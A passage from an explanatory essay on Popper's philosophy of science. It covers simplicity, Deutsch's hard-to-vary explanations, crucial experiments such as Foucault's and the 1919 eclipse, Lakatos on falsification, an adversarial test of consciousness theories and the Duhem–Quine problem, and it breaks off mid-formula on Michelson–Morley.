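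Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had also measured simplicity by the number of adjustable constants, but they drew the opposite conclusion about probability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes their 1921 simplicity postulate as assigning higher prior probabilities to simpler equations. One way to do this is to assign 1/2 to the simplest family of curves, 1/4 to the next and 1/8 to the one after that, so that the total never exceeds 1.

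Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability. Compare the two families

- line: *y* = *a* + *bx*
- parabola: *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

Every line is also in the parabola family, with *c* = 0. If the true law is a line, it therefore belongs to both families, so the parabola family can't be less probable than the line family. The entry on simplicity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply on Jeffreys's behalf, which is to limit the parabola family to curves where *c* is not 0. The families then have no members in common, so Jeffreys can give the line family a higher probability without contradiction.

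Popper's objection therefore defeats the postulate only where one family contains the other. Fleig-Goldstein, in seminar notes on the philosopher Elliott Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, reports that Sober finds the repaired version implausible because it makes *c* = 0 more probable than all other values of *c* together. Fleig-Goldstein answers that this seems to assume what Sober needs to show. Popper doesn't have to win this argument to decide what to test, though, because the advice he quotes from the British philosopher William Kneale holds whichever hypothesis is more probable. Kneale recommended starting with the simplest hypothesis that fits the known facts, since we can get rid of it most quickly if it is false.

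The comparison also depends on what "simple" means. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, points out that people often describe simpler theories as having fewer adjustable constants, and also as making fewer assumptions. Here the two descriptions conflict. The line has fewer constants, but it is the parabola hypothesis with the further assumption that *c* = 0. Popper can accept this because he values the line for assuming more. But he then needs to explain why some extra assumptions do not improve a theory.

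### Jeffreys's middle name

Fleig-Goldstein argues against Popper's account of simplicity by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that a set of measurements lies on a curve of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². The second adds that Jeffreys's middle name was Geoffrey. The second is less probable and easier to falsify, because either a measurement or a birth certificate could refute it. But nobody would call it simpler or a better account of the measurements.

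Counting observations doesn't solve this problem for Popper, because both hypotheses on the graph take four points to refute. When two theories tie on that count, he compares them by inclusion, which favours the one with the middle name. Popper says that nothing depends on the word "simplicity", so he could give it up, but under his rule scientists should still prefer the padded hypothesis.

He knew that people could pad theories in this way. In the 1963 chapter he notes that anyone can make an ad hoc theory testable by joining it to some fantastic prediction. He sets three requirements there for a theory that is to count as an advance:

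1. **A unifying idea.** The theory should start from a simple, new and powerful idea that connects things previously thought unconnected, as gravitational attraction connects planets and apples.
2. **Independent testability.** It should have new testable consequences, beyond the facts that its inventor designed it to explain.
3. **Some success.** It should pass some new and severe tests, meaning tests that it would be expected to fail if it were false.

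Before doing any experiment, scientists can check whether a theory has a unifying idea and is independently testable, but they cannot tell whether its predictions succeed until they test them. Popper requires successful predictions to rule out theories padded with extra claims, because a fantastic prediction will normally fail. This works only if the added claim is false. A hypothesis padded with the claim that Jeffreys's middle name was Geoffrey would meet the requirement if that was his middle name.

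Popper's requirement of a unifying idea deals with the case better, since no idea connects the curve with the name. His later restriction to shared problems also deals with it better, because the problem was how two measured quantities are related, and the name is not part of the answer. The padded hypothesis does contain more information, so the objection refutes the bare rule "prefer more content", but not a rule that prefers more content relevant to the problem. Applying the amended rule requires judging what is relevant, however, and Popper concedes that his requirement of a unifying idea is "a bit vague".

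Popper has to defend his demand that theories pass some of their tests, because he admires some theories that failed at once. He calls one of these marvellous, the theory of how atoms and light interact that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger refuted it by experiment almost immediately. Popper still thinks that science needs theories that survive for a while. If every new theory failed its first test, scientists would have no clue which part of it was wrong. They could also go on indefinitely inventing theories that explained the latest refutation and then failed, without getting any nearer to the truth. His former student Joseph Agassi rejected the requirement as a leftover from the search for verification. Popper admitted that there might be "a whiff of verification" about it, but he did not drop the requirement.

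### Why these rules?

Nicholas Maxwell's *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* (1972) collects several complaints that Popper's rules are too strict. One is that a new theory with much less content than the old one may still deserve attention, because it solves a problem the old one could not and may gain content as people develop it. Maxwell doesn't think this weakens Popper's position much, because any long-term plan has to allow short-term exceptions, just as a general who wants to win a war may sensibly retreat from a town.

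Maxwell worries that Popper gives no reason to think Popper's rules for choosing between theories serve the aims of science better than other rules would. If the aim is just to propose and reject theories in Popper's way, the rules serve it trivially, but that doesn't explain why the resulting theories are worth having. Maxwell proposes that science should take the search for explanations as a fundamental aim. This would give Popper's demand for a unifying idea a purpose, since a theory that joins a curve to an unrelated claim about someone's middle name explains no more than the curve does.

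It doesn't make the idea of unity precise. In a later paper on simplicity, Maxwell points out that a change of terminology can make a simple theory look complex, or a complex one simple, so any test of unity has to concern a theory's claims about the world rather than its formulation. He proposes that fundamental physics as a whole is simpler the closer it comes to fitting the thesis that the universe has a unified dynamic structure. That may help physicists judge a candidate for a fundamental law, but it is less clear how a biologist would use it to compare two hypotheses about swan migration.

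### Theories as explanations

Deutsch bases his version of Popper's method on explanation. For him, a scientific theory is a conjecture about what exists, how it behaves and how that accounts for the things that need explaining, and its predictions are only part of it. So the three faults for which he would reject a theory without testing it are all faults of explanation: it fails to account for its subject, it conflicts with otherwise good explanations, or it can be adapted to fit anything.

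A bad explanation is different from a false one. A theory's truth doesn't change, but whether it is a good explanation depends on what else people know at the time. A good explanation may even contain less truth than a bad one. Deutsch hopes that when scientists correct the faults they can see, they will also correct real errors.

Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, uses a Greek myth about the seasons to show what is wrong with a theory that is too easy to adapt. Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld, and her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, makes the earth cold and barren out of grief. The myth accounts for a yearly winter in Greece, and it also has the testable consequence that winter should come everywhere at once. A Greek who sailed far enough south could have found that it doesn't, but believers could then have said that Demeter drives the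 warmth away from herself and into the south. Nothing in the myth rules out this change, because only the storyteller's say-so connects grief with cold.

The modern explanation of the seasons is much harder to adjust, or "hard to vary" in Deutsch's phrase. The Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit and points in the same direction all year, so the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December. This is also why July is a winter month in Argentina. If travellers had found summer in both hemispheres at once, astronomers could not have rescued the theory by changing a detail, because the tilt that brings summer to the north also brings winter to the south.

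The example shows what Deutsch's criterion adds to falsifiability. The myth was falsifiable, so falsifiability alone gave no reason to reject it until someone made the voyage. A critic in Athens could have used Deutsch's criterion to object to it before then. The criterion also rules out including Jeffreys's middle name, since replacing Geoffrey with George leaves the account of the measurements exactly as good.

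### Measuring "hard to vary"

An obvious objection is that there is no agreed way to tell how hard an explanation is to vary, and small differences in how the idea is defined lead to different verdicts. A summary by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, calls an explanation hard to vary if no one can change or remove a detail without changing its predictions. By that definition, the padded hypothesis does well, because changing the middle name changes what the birth certificate should show. It does badly only if we ask, as Deutsch does, whether the middle name helps to account for what needs explaining.

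*Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* tries to express Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a hypothesis's probability in the light of evidence. A vague theory spreads its probability over many outcomes. If an experiment has ten possible results, a vague theory might give each a probability of 0.1, while a sharp one gives 0.91 to a single result and 0.01 to each of the others. If the favoured result occurs, the probability of the sharp theory relative to the vague one rises by a factor of 9.1. If any other result occurs, it falls by a factor of 10. This captures the risk that a precise theory runs, but that is close to what Popper already meant by content. A myth that fixed the date of the first frost would count as sharp, however arbitrary its story about Demeter. Deutsch also couldn't accept the proposal, because he doesn't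 assign probabilities to theories.

Deutsch says that he needs no precise criteria, and that "better" gives only a partial ordering, so some pairs of explanations can't be ranked. Popper's two methods also leave many pairs of theories unranked, and he thinks that any numerical scale of content covering all statements would be partly arbitrary. When the theories are curves, Popper's count of adjustable constants partly measures how easy an explanation is to vary, which is Deutsch's concern, because people can vary each constant to fit new data.

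Outside such cases, a critic can still show that a theory is easy to vary by producing a variant that others can check. For example, Demeter's happiness would have explained the seasons as well as her sadness does. If nobody produces a variant of the axis theory that explains the seasons equally well, the theory counts as hard to vary for the time being, though a more inventive critic may find one later.

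## How does an experiment decide between two theories?

When two theories both seem promising, Popper proposes testing a case where they predict incompatible results. Such a test is called a crucial experiment. The name goes back to Francis Bacon, who took it from the crosses that show travellers the way at an intersection.

The French physicist Léon Foucault carried out a famous one in 1850, when he compared the speed of light in air and in water. The reasoning went like this:

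1. There were two theories. In Newton's, light is a stream of tiny projectiles. In that of Christiaan Huygens and his successors, it is a wave.
2. Both sides accepted the same background knowledge about lenses, mirrors and the angle at which water bends a ray.
3. The theories explained the bending in opposite ways. Newton's projectiles speed up as the water attracts them, by a factor of about 1.33, which would give them a speed of roughly 400,000 kilometres per second. Waves slow down by the same factor, to about 225,000.
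4. Foucault sent light through air and through water and back to a spinning mirror. The slower light returns later, when the mirror has turned further, so its image lands further to one side. The image from the water showed that light travels more slowly there.
5. Newton's theory, taken together with the background knowledge, had therefore made a false prediction. The wave theory had made a true one.

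Let *T*₁ be the wave theory, *T*₂ Newton's theory, *B* the shared background knowledge and *p* the prediction that light is slower in water.

- If *T*₁ and *B*, then *p*.
- If *T*₂ and *B*, then not *p*.
- The result is *p*.
- Therefore *T*₂ and *B* are not both true, and anyone who accepts *B* must reject *T*₂.

The result does not establish whether *T*₁ is true. Inferring its truth from *p* would repeat the invalid argument from white swans. A crucial experiment can also count against both theories, as when one predicts a reading of 1, the other predicts 2, and the reading is 3.

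### Popper's answer to Duhem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, used Foucault's result to argue that crucial experiments are impossible in physics. The first of his two reasons was that Foucault compared two whole systems of optics rather than two single hypotheses. Newton's system combined the idea that light consists of projectiles with assumptions about the forces that water exerts on them, and the result does not show which part is wrong. Duhem was sure that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

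His second reason is that refuting one hypothesis does not prove the other. A geometer can prove a theorem by showing that its denial leads to an absurdity, because one of the two must be true. But light could be something other than projectiles or waves in an ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as a periodic electrical disturbance, which neither side had considered in 1850. Physicists never know that they have listed every possible hypothesis, so eliminating all but one does not prove the last.

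Popper accepts the second argument but thinks it doesn't apply to his view. In a note to the *Logic*, he says that Duhem rejected crucial experiments because he thought of them as verifications, whereas Popper claims only that crucial falsifying experiments are possible. The wave theory remained a conjecture after its success in 1850, and rightly so, since physicists now describe light by a quantum theory that fits neither of the old pictures.

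Popper replies to the first argument that both theories are combined with the same background knowledge, so the experiment decides between two systems that differ only in the theories being tested. He concedes that the losing theory fails together with its background, and that a later crucial experiment may show that the background was at fault.

This lets Popper choose between the two systems being tested, but it doesn't show that every version of the losing hypothesis is false. For Foucault's two systems to differ only in the theories at stake, we have to count Newton's forces as part of his theory of light. The projectile theory that Duhem imagined, with different forces, is then a third system that Foucault did not test. So Popper can say that the wave theory beat Newton's theory of light, but not that Foucault ruled out particles of light.

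*Crucial Experiments (2026)* reaches a similar position by distinguishing "crucial" from "decisive", which Duhem's argument conflates. An experiment is crucial if it tests two or more rival theories and, when successful, favours only one of them. It need not be decisive or refute every possible rival. But the article says that the experiment confirms the favoured theory, whereas Popper would say only that the theory is better corroborated.

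### The eclipse of 1919

Popper's model of a good test was the measurement of starlight during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls that the result thrilled him and his fellow students in Vienna, although few of them would have said they believed Einstein's theory of gravitation. He was impressed by the risk Einstein had taken.

Einstein's theory implies that the Sun bends light passing near it, so that stars close to the Sun in the sky appear to have moved slightly away from it. The Sun's glare normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse and compare the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. The predicted angle is

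4*GM*/(*c*²*r*),

where *G* is the constant of gravitation, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light and *r* the distance from the Sun's centre at which the ray passes. For a ray that grazes the Sun's edge this comes to about 8.5 millionths of a radian, or 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.

If light consists of projectiles that obey Newton's law of gravitation, it bends by about 0.87 arcseconds, half the 1.75 that Einstein's theory predicts. Popper writes that everybody before Einstein would have expected results incompatible with Einstein's theory, but he admits in a note that this is slightly oversimplified, because half the bending can be derived from Newton's theory. Astronomers therefore had to distinguish between no bending, 0.87 arcseconds and 1.75 arcseconds.

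The difference between the two predictions was hard to measure. The deflection of starlight is inversely proportional to the light's distance from the Sun's centre. The nearest usable stars were about two solar radii from the centre, where Einstein's theory predicts a deflection of about 0.87 arcseconds and Newton's about 0.44. Observers had to measure several stars and use the results to calculate the deflection at the Sun's edge.

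Two British expeditions took the photographs. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, and Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to the island of Principe, off West Africa. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, published the results with Eddington and Davidson in 1920:

| Telescope | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Probable error |
|---|---|---|
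| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 | 0.12 |
| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | none quoted |

A "probable error" of 0.12 means there is an even chance that the random error is no larger than 0.12. The 4-inch telescope's result is 0.23 above Einstein's value, or about two probable errors, and 1.11 above the Newtonian value, or more than nine. The Principe result is much weaker. Cloud left Eddington with two useful plates showing five stars each. His figure is within half a probable error of Einstein's value, but it is only two and a half probable errors from the Newtonian value, and random errors that large occur about one time in ten.

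The 0.93 in the third row is close to the Newtonian prediction, but the astronomers gave it little weight because the star images were blurred. They thought the Sun had heated the mirror that fed light into the telescope and so spoiled the focus. A change of focus can alter the scale of a photograph, which moves all the stars outwards or inwards and is easy to confuse with the bending of light. The plates gave about 0.9 if the scale had changed and roughly 1.5 if the heat had only blurred the images, and they were too blurred to settle which had happened.

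Some later critics, including the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour, suspected that Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity had influenced this decision. There are two good reasons to think the astronomers were right. The party at Sobral recorded the loss of focus when they developed the plates, before anyone had measured a deflection from them. In 1979, staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine. They got 1.90 from the 4-inch telescope, with a standard error of 0.11, and 1.55 from the discounted astrographic plates, with a standard error of 0.34. The plates that had seemed to favour Newton now fit Einstein's prediction better than Newton's, though not by enough to decide between the theories on their own.

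The case against the Newtonian value in 1919 depended mainly on seven stars photographed through one small telescope. Popper admits that the instruments of the day could not give complete certainty, but says the important point was that Einstein's theory could have failed.

The eclipse also shows why passing a test does not verify a theory. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a rival theory of gravitation with an adjustable constant. For values of the constant that Dicke thought plausible, the theory predicts that light bends by a little over 1.6 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. The 1919 plates were not precise enough to distinguish this from Einstein's 1.75. Much more precise radio measurements later ruled those values out.

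### Does a refutation need a rival?

If nobody had thought of Einstein's theory, astronomers who measured the Sun deflecting starlight by 1.98 arcseconds could have concluded that Newton's theory was refuted, or they could have treated the result as an unsolved puzzle. Philosophers who build on Popper's work disagree about which would have been correct.

Popper does not require a replacement theory before an existing one can be rejected. His demand for a reproducible effect already protects theories from isolated results. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, a result that Einstein's theory of relativity rules out. The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade later wrote that his audience of physicists should have abandoned relativity at once, or at least treated it as provisional. Physics World's *Finding the flaw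 in falsifiability* replies that suspending the theory over a single contrary experiment would have been irrational, and treats the episode as evidence against Popper's principle. But Popper's rule about reproducible effects supports the physicists' decision to keep the theory. He would object, however, to the idea that relativity was ever more than provisional.

However, an effect can be reproducible only because the equipment is faulty. In 2011 physicists timed neutrinos travelling from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy about 730 kilometres away. The particles seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The team repeated the measurement within weeks, using shorter pulses, and got nearly the same result. They then found a badly attached optical cable. Another team's detector in the same laboratory showed no such effect. Popper's rule works here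 only if "reproducible" means reproducible with independent equipment, because repeating the experiment with the same loose cable repeats the error.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked with Popper in London, thought that no rule of this kind could be enough. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, holds that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". A theory *T* counts as falsified only when someone has proposed a rival *T*′ such that:

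1. *T*′ predicts new facts, which *T* makes improbable or forbids.
2. *T*′ explains everything that *T* had successfully explained, within the limits of observational error.
3. Some of the new predictions have turned out to be correct.

Einstein's theory meets all three conditions. It predicted a deflection that Newton's theory rules out, it gives almost the same orbits as Newton's for most planets, and the eclipse plates matched the predicted deflection. Lakatos adds that scientists need hindsight to tell a crucial experiment from the many anomalies around it. Mercury's orbit, for example, had puzzled astronomers for decades before Einstein's theory made it evidence against Newton's.

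Lakatos's main argument is that anyone can protect a theory from a bad result by adding a further hypothesis. If nobody has done so, this may only show that nobody has been inventive enough. Popper had remarked in a footnote that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready before they falsify one. Lakatos answers that they must have one. He also points out that new theories inherit many of the old ones' anomalies. If an anomaly were enough to refute a theory, scientists would have to reject the replacement along with the original.

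Lakatos makes a good argument about when to replace a theory, but it is less convincing about when to conclude that one is false. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that decaying cobalt nuclei lined up in a magnetic field emit more electrons in one direction than in the other. This contradicted the law of parity, which says that a process and its mirror image are equally possible. Within weeks, physicists stopped treating parity as a universal law, though they did not yet have an agreed theory of the force involved. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang had already suggested that the law might fail in such decays, and Lakatos could count that as a rival theory, but their suggestion did not explain the law's earlier successes, as his second condition requires. He has in effect redefined "falsified" to mean "superseded", but people can find out that a law is false without having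 another to replace it.

Deutsch calls a theory "problematic" when an experiment goes against it, meaning that something is wrong and needs explaining. He considers the theory refuted only when it is no longer a good explanation and some rival is a good explanation of the same things or more. Without a good rival, an experiment can only make a theory problematic. Denying the theory doesn't provide such a rival, because "gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime" doesn't explain why anything falls.

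Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one of them is false, and Deutsch presumes that both are. Physicists still expect the predictions of each to hold in any currently proposed experiment, because no single rival explains what either of them explains. If "refuted" meant "known to have something wrong with it", physicists would have to call at least one of their two best theories refuted, without knowing which, and keep using both.

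Lakatos requires the rival theory to have successfully predicted a new fact, whereas Deutsch requires only that it explain the awkward result and everything else well, while the old theory does not. If general relativity had been produced in 1920, after the 1919 eclipse photographs were developed, and had made no further predictions that anyone could yet check, the deflection of starlight could still have counted as a new fact for Lakatos. He counts a fact that was already known as new if the rival explains it and the older theory made it improbable. But a rival that only gave a better explanation of what Newton's theory already covered would fail Lakatos's requirement to predict something new, though it might satisfy Deutsch.

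All three agree that one stray result settles nothing, and all three would have dropped Newton's theory in favour of Einstein's. The disagreement with Popper is limited to theories that have failed reproducibly but have no replacement yet. Popper calls such a theory falsified and Deutsch calls it problematic, but neither tells an engineer to stop using it where it works. The dispute matters little when choosing between two theories, because a rival already exists. It matters more to a scientist who has only one theory, because calling the theory falsified gives a stronger reason to look for another.

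### Refuting a theory that predicted nothing false

In the examples so far, the losing theory made a false prediction. Deutsch argues that, on his account, an experiment can also refute a theory whose predictions were all correct.

He imagines two theories, D and E, that contradict each other. Both are good explanations of everything known so far, and the only thing wrong with either is that the other exists. For a certain experiment, D predicts one particular result, while E allows every possible result. To make this concrete, take a sealed box with a button and ten lamps. According to D, the maker wired the button to lamp 1 only. According to E, the button can set off any of the lamps, and the theory gives no odds. Three things might happen when someone presses it:

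- Lamp 2 lights. D now has a problem, because its prediction failed. E has none, since the one thing wrong with it was the existence of a good rival.
- Lamp 1 lights. Both theories allowed this. But D explains why it was lamp 1 and not another, and E does not, so E has acquired a problem.
- Lamp 1 lights on every one of twenty presses. This is an apparent regularity, which D explains and E leaves unexplained. E has become a bad explanation with a good rival, and so it is refuted.

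The experiment needs a rival to E. E is consistent with any single result, so if nobody had thought of D, seeing lamp 1 light once would not have counted against E, and there would have been no reason to press the button.

A defender of E could call the run of twenty a coincidence. Deutsch answers that coincidence is a bad explanation because it could account for any result. The defender could do better by adding a theory G that explains why lamp 1 must light under these conditions and how the others might light under different ones. E and G together might then be a good explanation again. The refutation of E is tentative, like any other, and E may still be true.

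E rules out none of the ten results, so by Popper's definition none of them can falsify it. He could still prefer D, because D ruled out nine of the ten and passed the test twenty times. Popper's and Deutsch's accounts therefore both favor D, but they disagree about whether the experiment tested E at all. This disagreement matters to Deutsch because of Everettian quantum theory, which holds that every possible result of a measurement occurs, each observed by a different instance of the observer. Critics have called the theory untestable because it seems to predict only that everything possible happens. Deutsch denies that this is all it predicts, but he first wants to show that even a theory that predicted nothing more could fail a test.

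Deutsch says that the twenty presses are only twenty more things to explain, and that they help D solely by causing trouble for E. Reading them as support for D would bring induction back. He doesn't specify how many presses make a regularity, and people who disagree can press the button again. This is reasonable as far as E is concerned, but a theory on which lamp 1 lights for the first twenty presses and lamp 2 ever afterwards has the same record as D. The presses can't decide between that theory and D, so Deutsch has to reject it as a bad explanation, as he would have done before the first press.

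### When both theories fail

Crucial experiments are easier to arrange in physics than in most sciences, because rival physical theories often predict different numbers for the same quantity. A recent attempt at a crucial experiment in the study of consciousness shows what can happen when rival theories don't make such predictions.

The two theories concern how brain activity gives rise to experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. A sudden burst of activity called "ignition" starts the broadcast. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the relevant network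 to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

Supporters of each theory had mostly tested it in their own way, and the results tended to depend on the method. So leading supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on an experiment, each theory's predictions and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The study included 256 people, of whom 120 had MRI scans, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

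All participants did the same task. They watched for a few targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures were easy to see, so a theory's supporters could not blame a failure on faint images. In each block, half of the pictures belonged to categories irrelevant to the task, which helped separate the brain activity involved in seeing a picture from that involved in searching for a target. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, they used a third of the data to refine their methods and the rest for the final test.

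There were three predictions:

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | What Ferrante and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back of the cortex carries it, and adding prefrontal activity gives no further information | Category in both places, orientation reliably only at the back |
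| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | A prefrontal burst at the start but none at the end; some lasting activity at the back |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas for faces or objects briefly link up with the prefrontal cortex | The same areas stay linked with early visual areas | The agreed measure supported neither |

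The workspace theory did worst on the second question. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to be the reason, because many of the same electrodes responded strongly when a picture appeared, and the same analysis found paired bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas. The theory also had trouble with the first question. A computer program could use prefrontal recordings to tell with about 70% accuracy whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but it found almost no information there about which way a face was turned, even though participants could see this clearly.

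The result on the third question was the most damaging to integrated information theory. Its supporters had predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, but the researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than the theory required. The theory passed the second test by the agreed standard, but with qualifications. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long a picture lasted, and information about the direction of a face faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. In the theory's defence, only 12 electrodes happened to lie in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex for the corresponding test of the workspace theory. An additional analysis, not planned as the main test, did find brief links with the prefrontal cortex at about the time the workspace theory predicted.

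Ferrante and colleagues adopted Lakatos's view of falsification and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, without declaring a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* is blunter and says that neither theory's central prediction survived intact.

Part of the explanation is that the two theories of consciousness made predictions that could both be true or both be false. The workspace theory predicted bursts of activity at the front of the brain, and its rival predicted lasting activity at the back. In 1919, by contrast, Newton's and Einstein's theories gave different values for the same angle, so a value that agreed with one had to disagree with the other. The theories of consciousness do contradict each other about which activity matters for consciousness, but many of the agreed tests checked each theory separately, so a failure by one was not a success for the other. Even the finding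 that prefrontal recordings added no information was compatible with both, since according to the workspace theory the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it.

Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory took the results to favour their claim that the back of the cortex is enough for experience. Supporters of the workspace theory emphasised the prefrontal activity that the study did find, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that they have since published their own reading of the data. They could still argue that someone with no reason to care when a picture vanishes may not become conscious of its vanishing, in which case the theory would not require the missing second burst. The neutral researchers regard the change to a blank screen as a clear change in experience, and the prediction that the workspace side had agreed to beforehand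 was based on the same view.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Its authors include prominent supporters of both. Animal studies can record from single neurons, which the human study did not do. They may still not test the theories' central ideas, because researchers can currently test only where in the brain each theory places consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists could respond to results that contradict their theory by changing the location and keeping the mathematics.

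## What if a failed prediction can be blamed on something else?

If a supporter of integrated information theory responds to a failed prediction by saying that consciousness is located in a different part of the brain, they keep the theory and give up an assumption about location. Defenders of any theory can try this, because hardly any theory makes a prediction by itself. To predict where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, but also the masses and earlier positions of the planets, a theory of how air bends light, and the assumption that no unknown body is pulling on the planets. These extra assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses.

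Let *T* be the theory, *A* the auxiliary hypotheses and *O* the predicted observation.

- If *T* and *A*, then *O*.
- Not *O*.
- Therefore *T* and *A* are not both true.

The conclusion leaves open whether *T* is false, *A* is false, or both are. In practice *A* contains many assumptions. With a theory and three auxiliary hypotheses, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of true and false, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all four are true.

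### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, although Duhem and Quine claimed different things. Duhem was writing about physics, and his argument about Foucault's experiment is an instance of the thesis. A physicist can't read an ammeter without relying on a theory of electricity, but Duhem thought a physiologist could often see whether an animal's leg moved without relying on the theory under test.

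The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the claim to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He held that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they make large enough changes to their other beliefs, and that no statement is safe from revision, not even a law of logic.

Quine's claim goes further than the argument above, which shows that *T* may be true if *A* is false, but not that anyone can find a replacement for *A* that, together with *T*, predicts what happened. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that nothing guarantees an informative replacement, although a worthless one always exists, such as "If Newton's laws are true, the planet will be exactly where we saw it". Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial.

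A second experiment can also make it harder to blame a failed prediction on something other than *T*. If *T* fails once in combination with *A*₁ and again with *A*₂, then either *T* is false or *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both false. If the two sets of assumptions have nothing in common, a defender of *T* has to find two separate mistakes. Any assumption that both experiments share could still explain both failures.

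### Deciding what was observed

The argument also assumes that "not *O*" is true, but observers make mistakes. An astronomer who doubts a reported position can inspect the telescope or ask another observatory to look, but each check produces a further report that someone could doubt. Popper (1959) says in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that this process has no natural end, so scientists have to stop at basic statements that are easy to test and that they are likely to agree on.

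The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries saw three ways of dealing with such a chain: accepting a statement dogmatically, justifying statements for ever, or appealing to sense experience. Popper admits to a harmless version of each. Scientists accept some reports without further argument, but they can test them again if a doubt arises. The tests could go on for ever, but this would matter only if they were meant to prove something. Experience leads scientists to accept a report, but the report cannot be justified by experience, "no more than by thumping the table".

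Popper concludes that whether a theory is kept or rejected depends on scientists' decisions. He distinguishes this from conventionalism, the view that scientists adopt the laws of nature by agreement, much as they agree on the length of a metre. He says a conventionalist decides directly which laws to accept, preferring the simplest system, whereas his scientists decide only about particular events. He compares them to a jury, which decides what the defendant did but not what the law is. The jury's verdict may be false, and a court can overturn it.

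The comparison answers part of the charge that theory choice is arbitrary. Astronomers who accept that a planet was in a certain place at midnight can't also decide to keep a system that puts it somewhere else. If they regret accepting the report, they or their opponents can test it again.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected that supporters of rival theories may observe different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper's answer depends on scientists reaching agreement. Opponents can often agree on a more modest report of what was observed. In 1925, for instance, physicists disagreed about whether Dayton Miller had detected the ether, but they could all accept that the bands of light in his instrument had shifted. Popper concedes that if scientists could no longer agree on any basic statements, science would end in a new "Babel of Tongues".

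But the possibility of further tests doesn't explain why looking through a telescope is a better way to decide than tossing a coin. *The Problem of the Empirical Basis* argues that Popper's theory is incomplete without an account of experience. Popper could say that coin tosses at two observatories would soon give conflicting reports, whereas astronomers who look usually agree. That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it treats the astronomers' agreement as a sign that the planet is there, which comes close to the kind of support that Popper says observations never provide.

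### Popper's rules against rescues

Popper thinks the conventionalist's position is consistent, so logic alone can't prevent people from rescuing a theory. Scientists have to decide not to do it. He describes four kinds of rescue and proposes a rule for each:

- Someone adds an auxiliary hypothesis. Scientists should accept it only if it makes the whole system more testable.
- Someone changes a definition, for example by saying that a metal which melts at the wrong temperature isn't lead. Scientists may change definitions, but they must then test the system again as if it were new.
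- Someone doubts the experimenter. If other people can repeat the experiment, they should either accept its result or produce experiments that go against it.
- Someone doubts the theorist, and says that a cleverer one will eventually derive the right result from the theory. Scientists can ignore such promises.

Popper makes an exception for harmless assumptions about single events, such as blaming one unrepeatable reading on error. His example of a good auxiliary hypothesis is the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. It rules out many electron arrangements that physicists would otherwise have to allow.

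His example of a bad one is less successful. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by sending light along two arms at right angles and back. If an apparatus with arms of length *L* moves through the ether at speed *v*, in the direction of one arm, the round trips should take

- along the direction of motion: 2*L*/[*c*(1 − *v*²/*c*²)]
- across it: 2*L*/[*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)].

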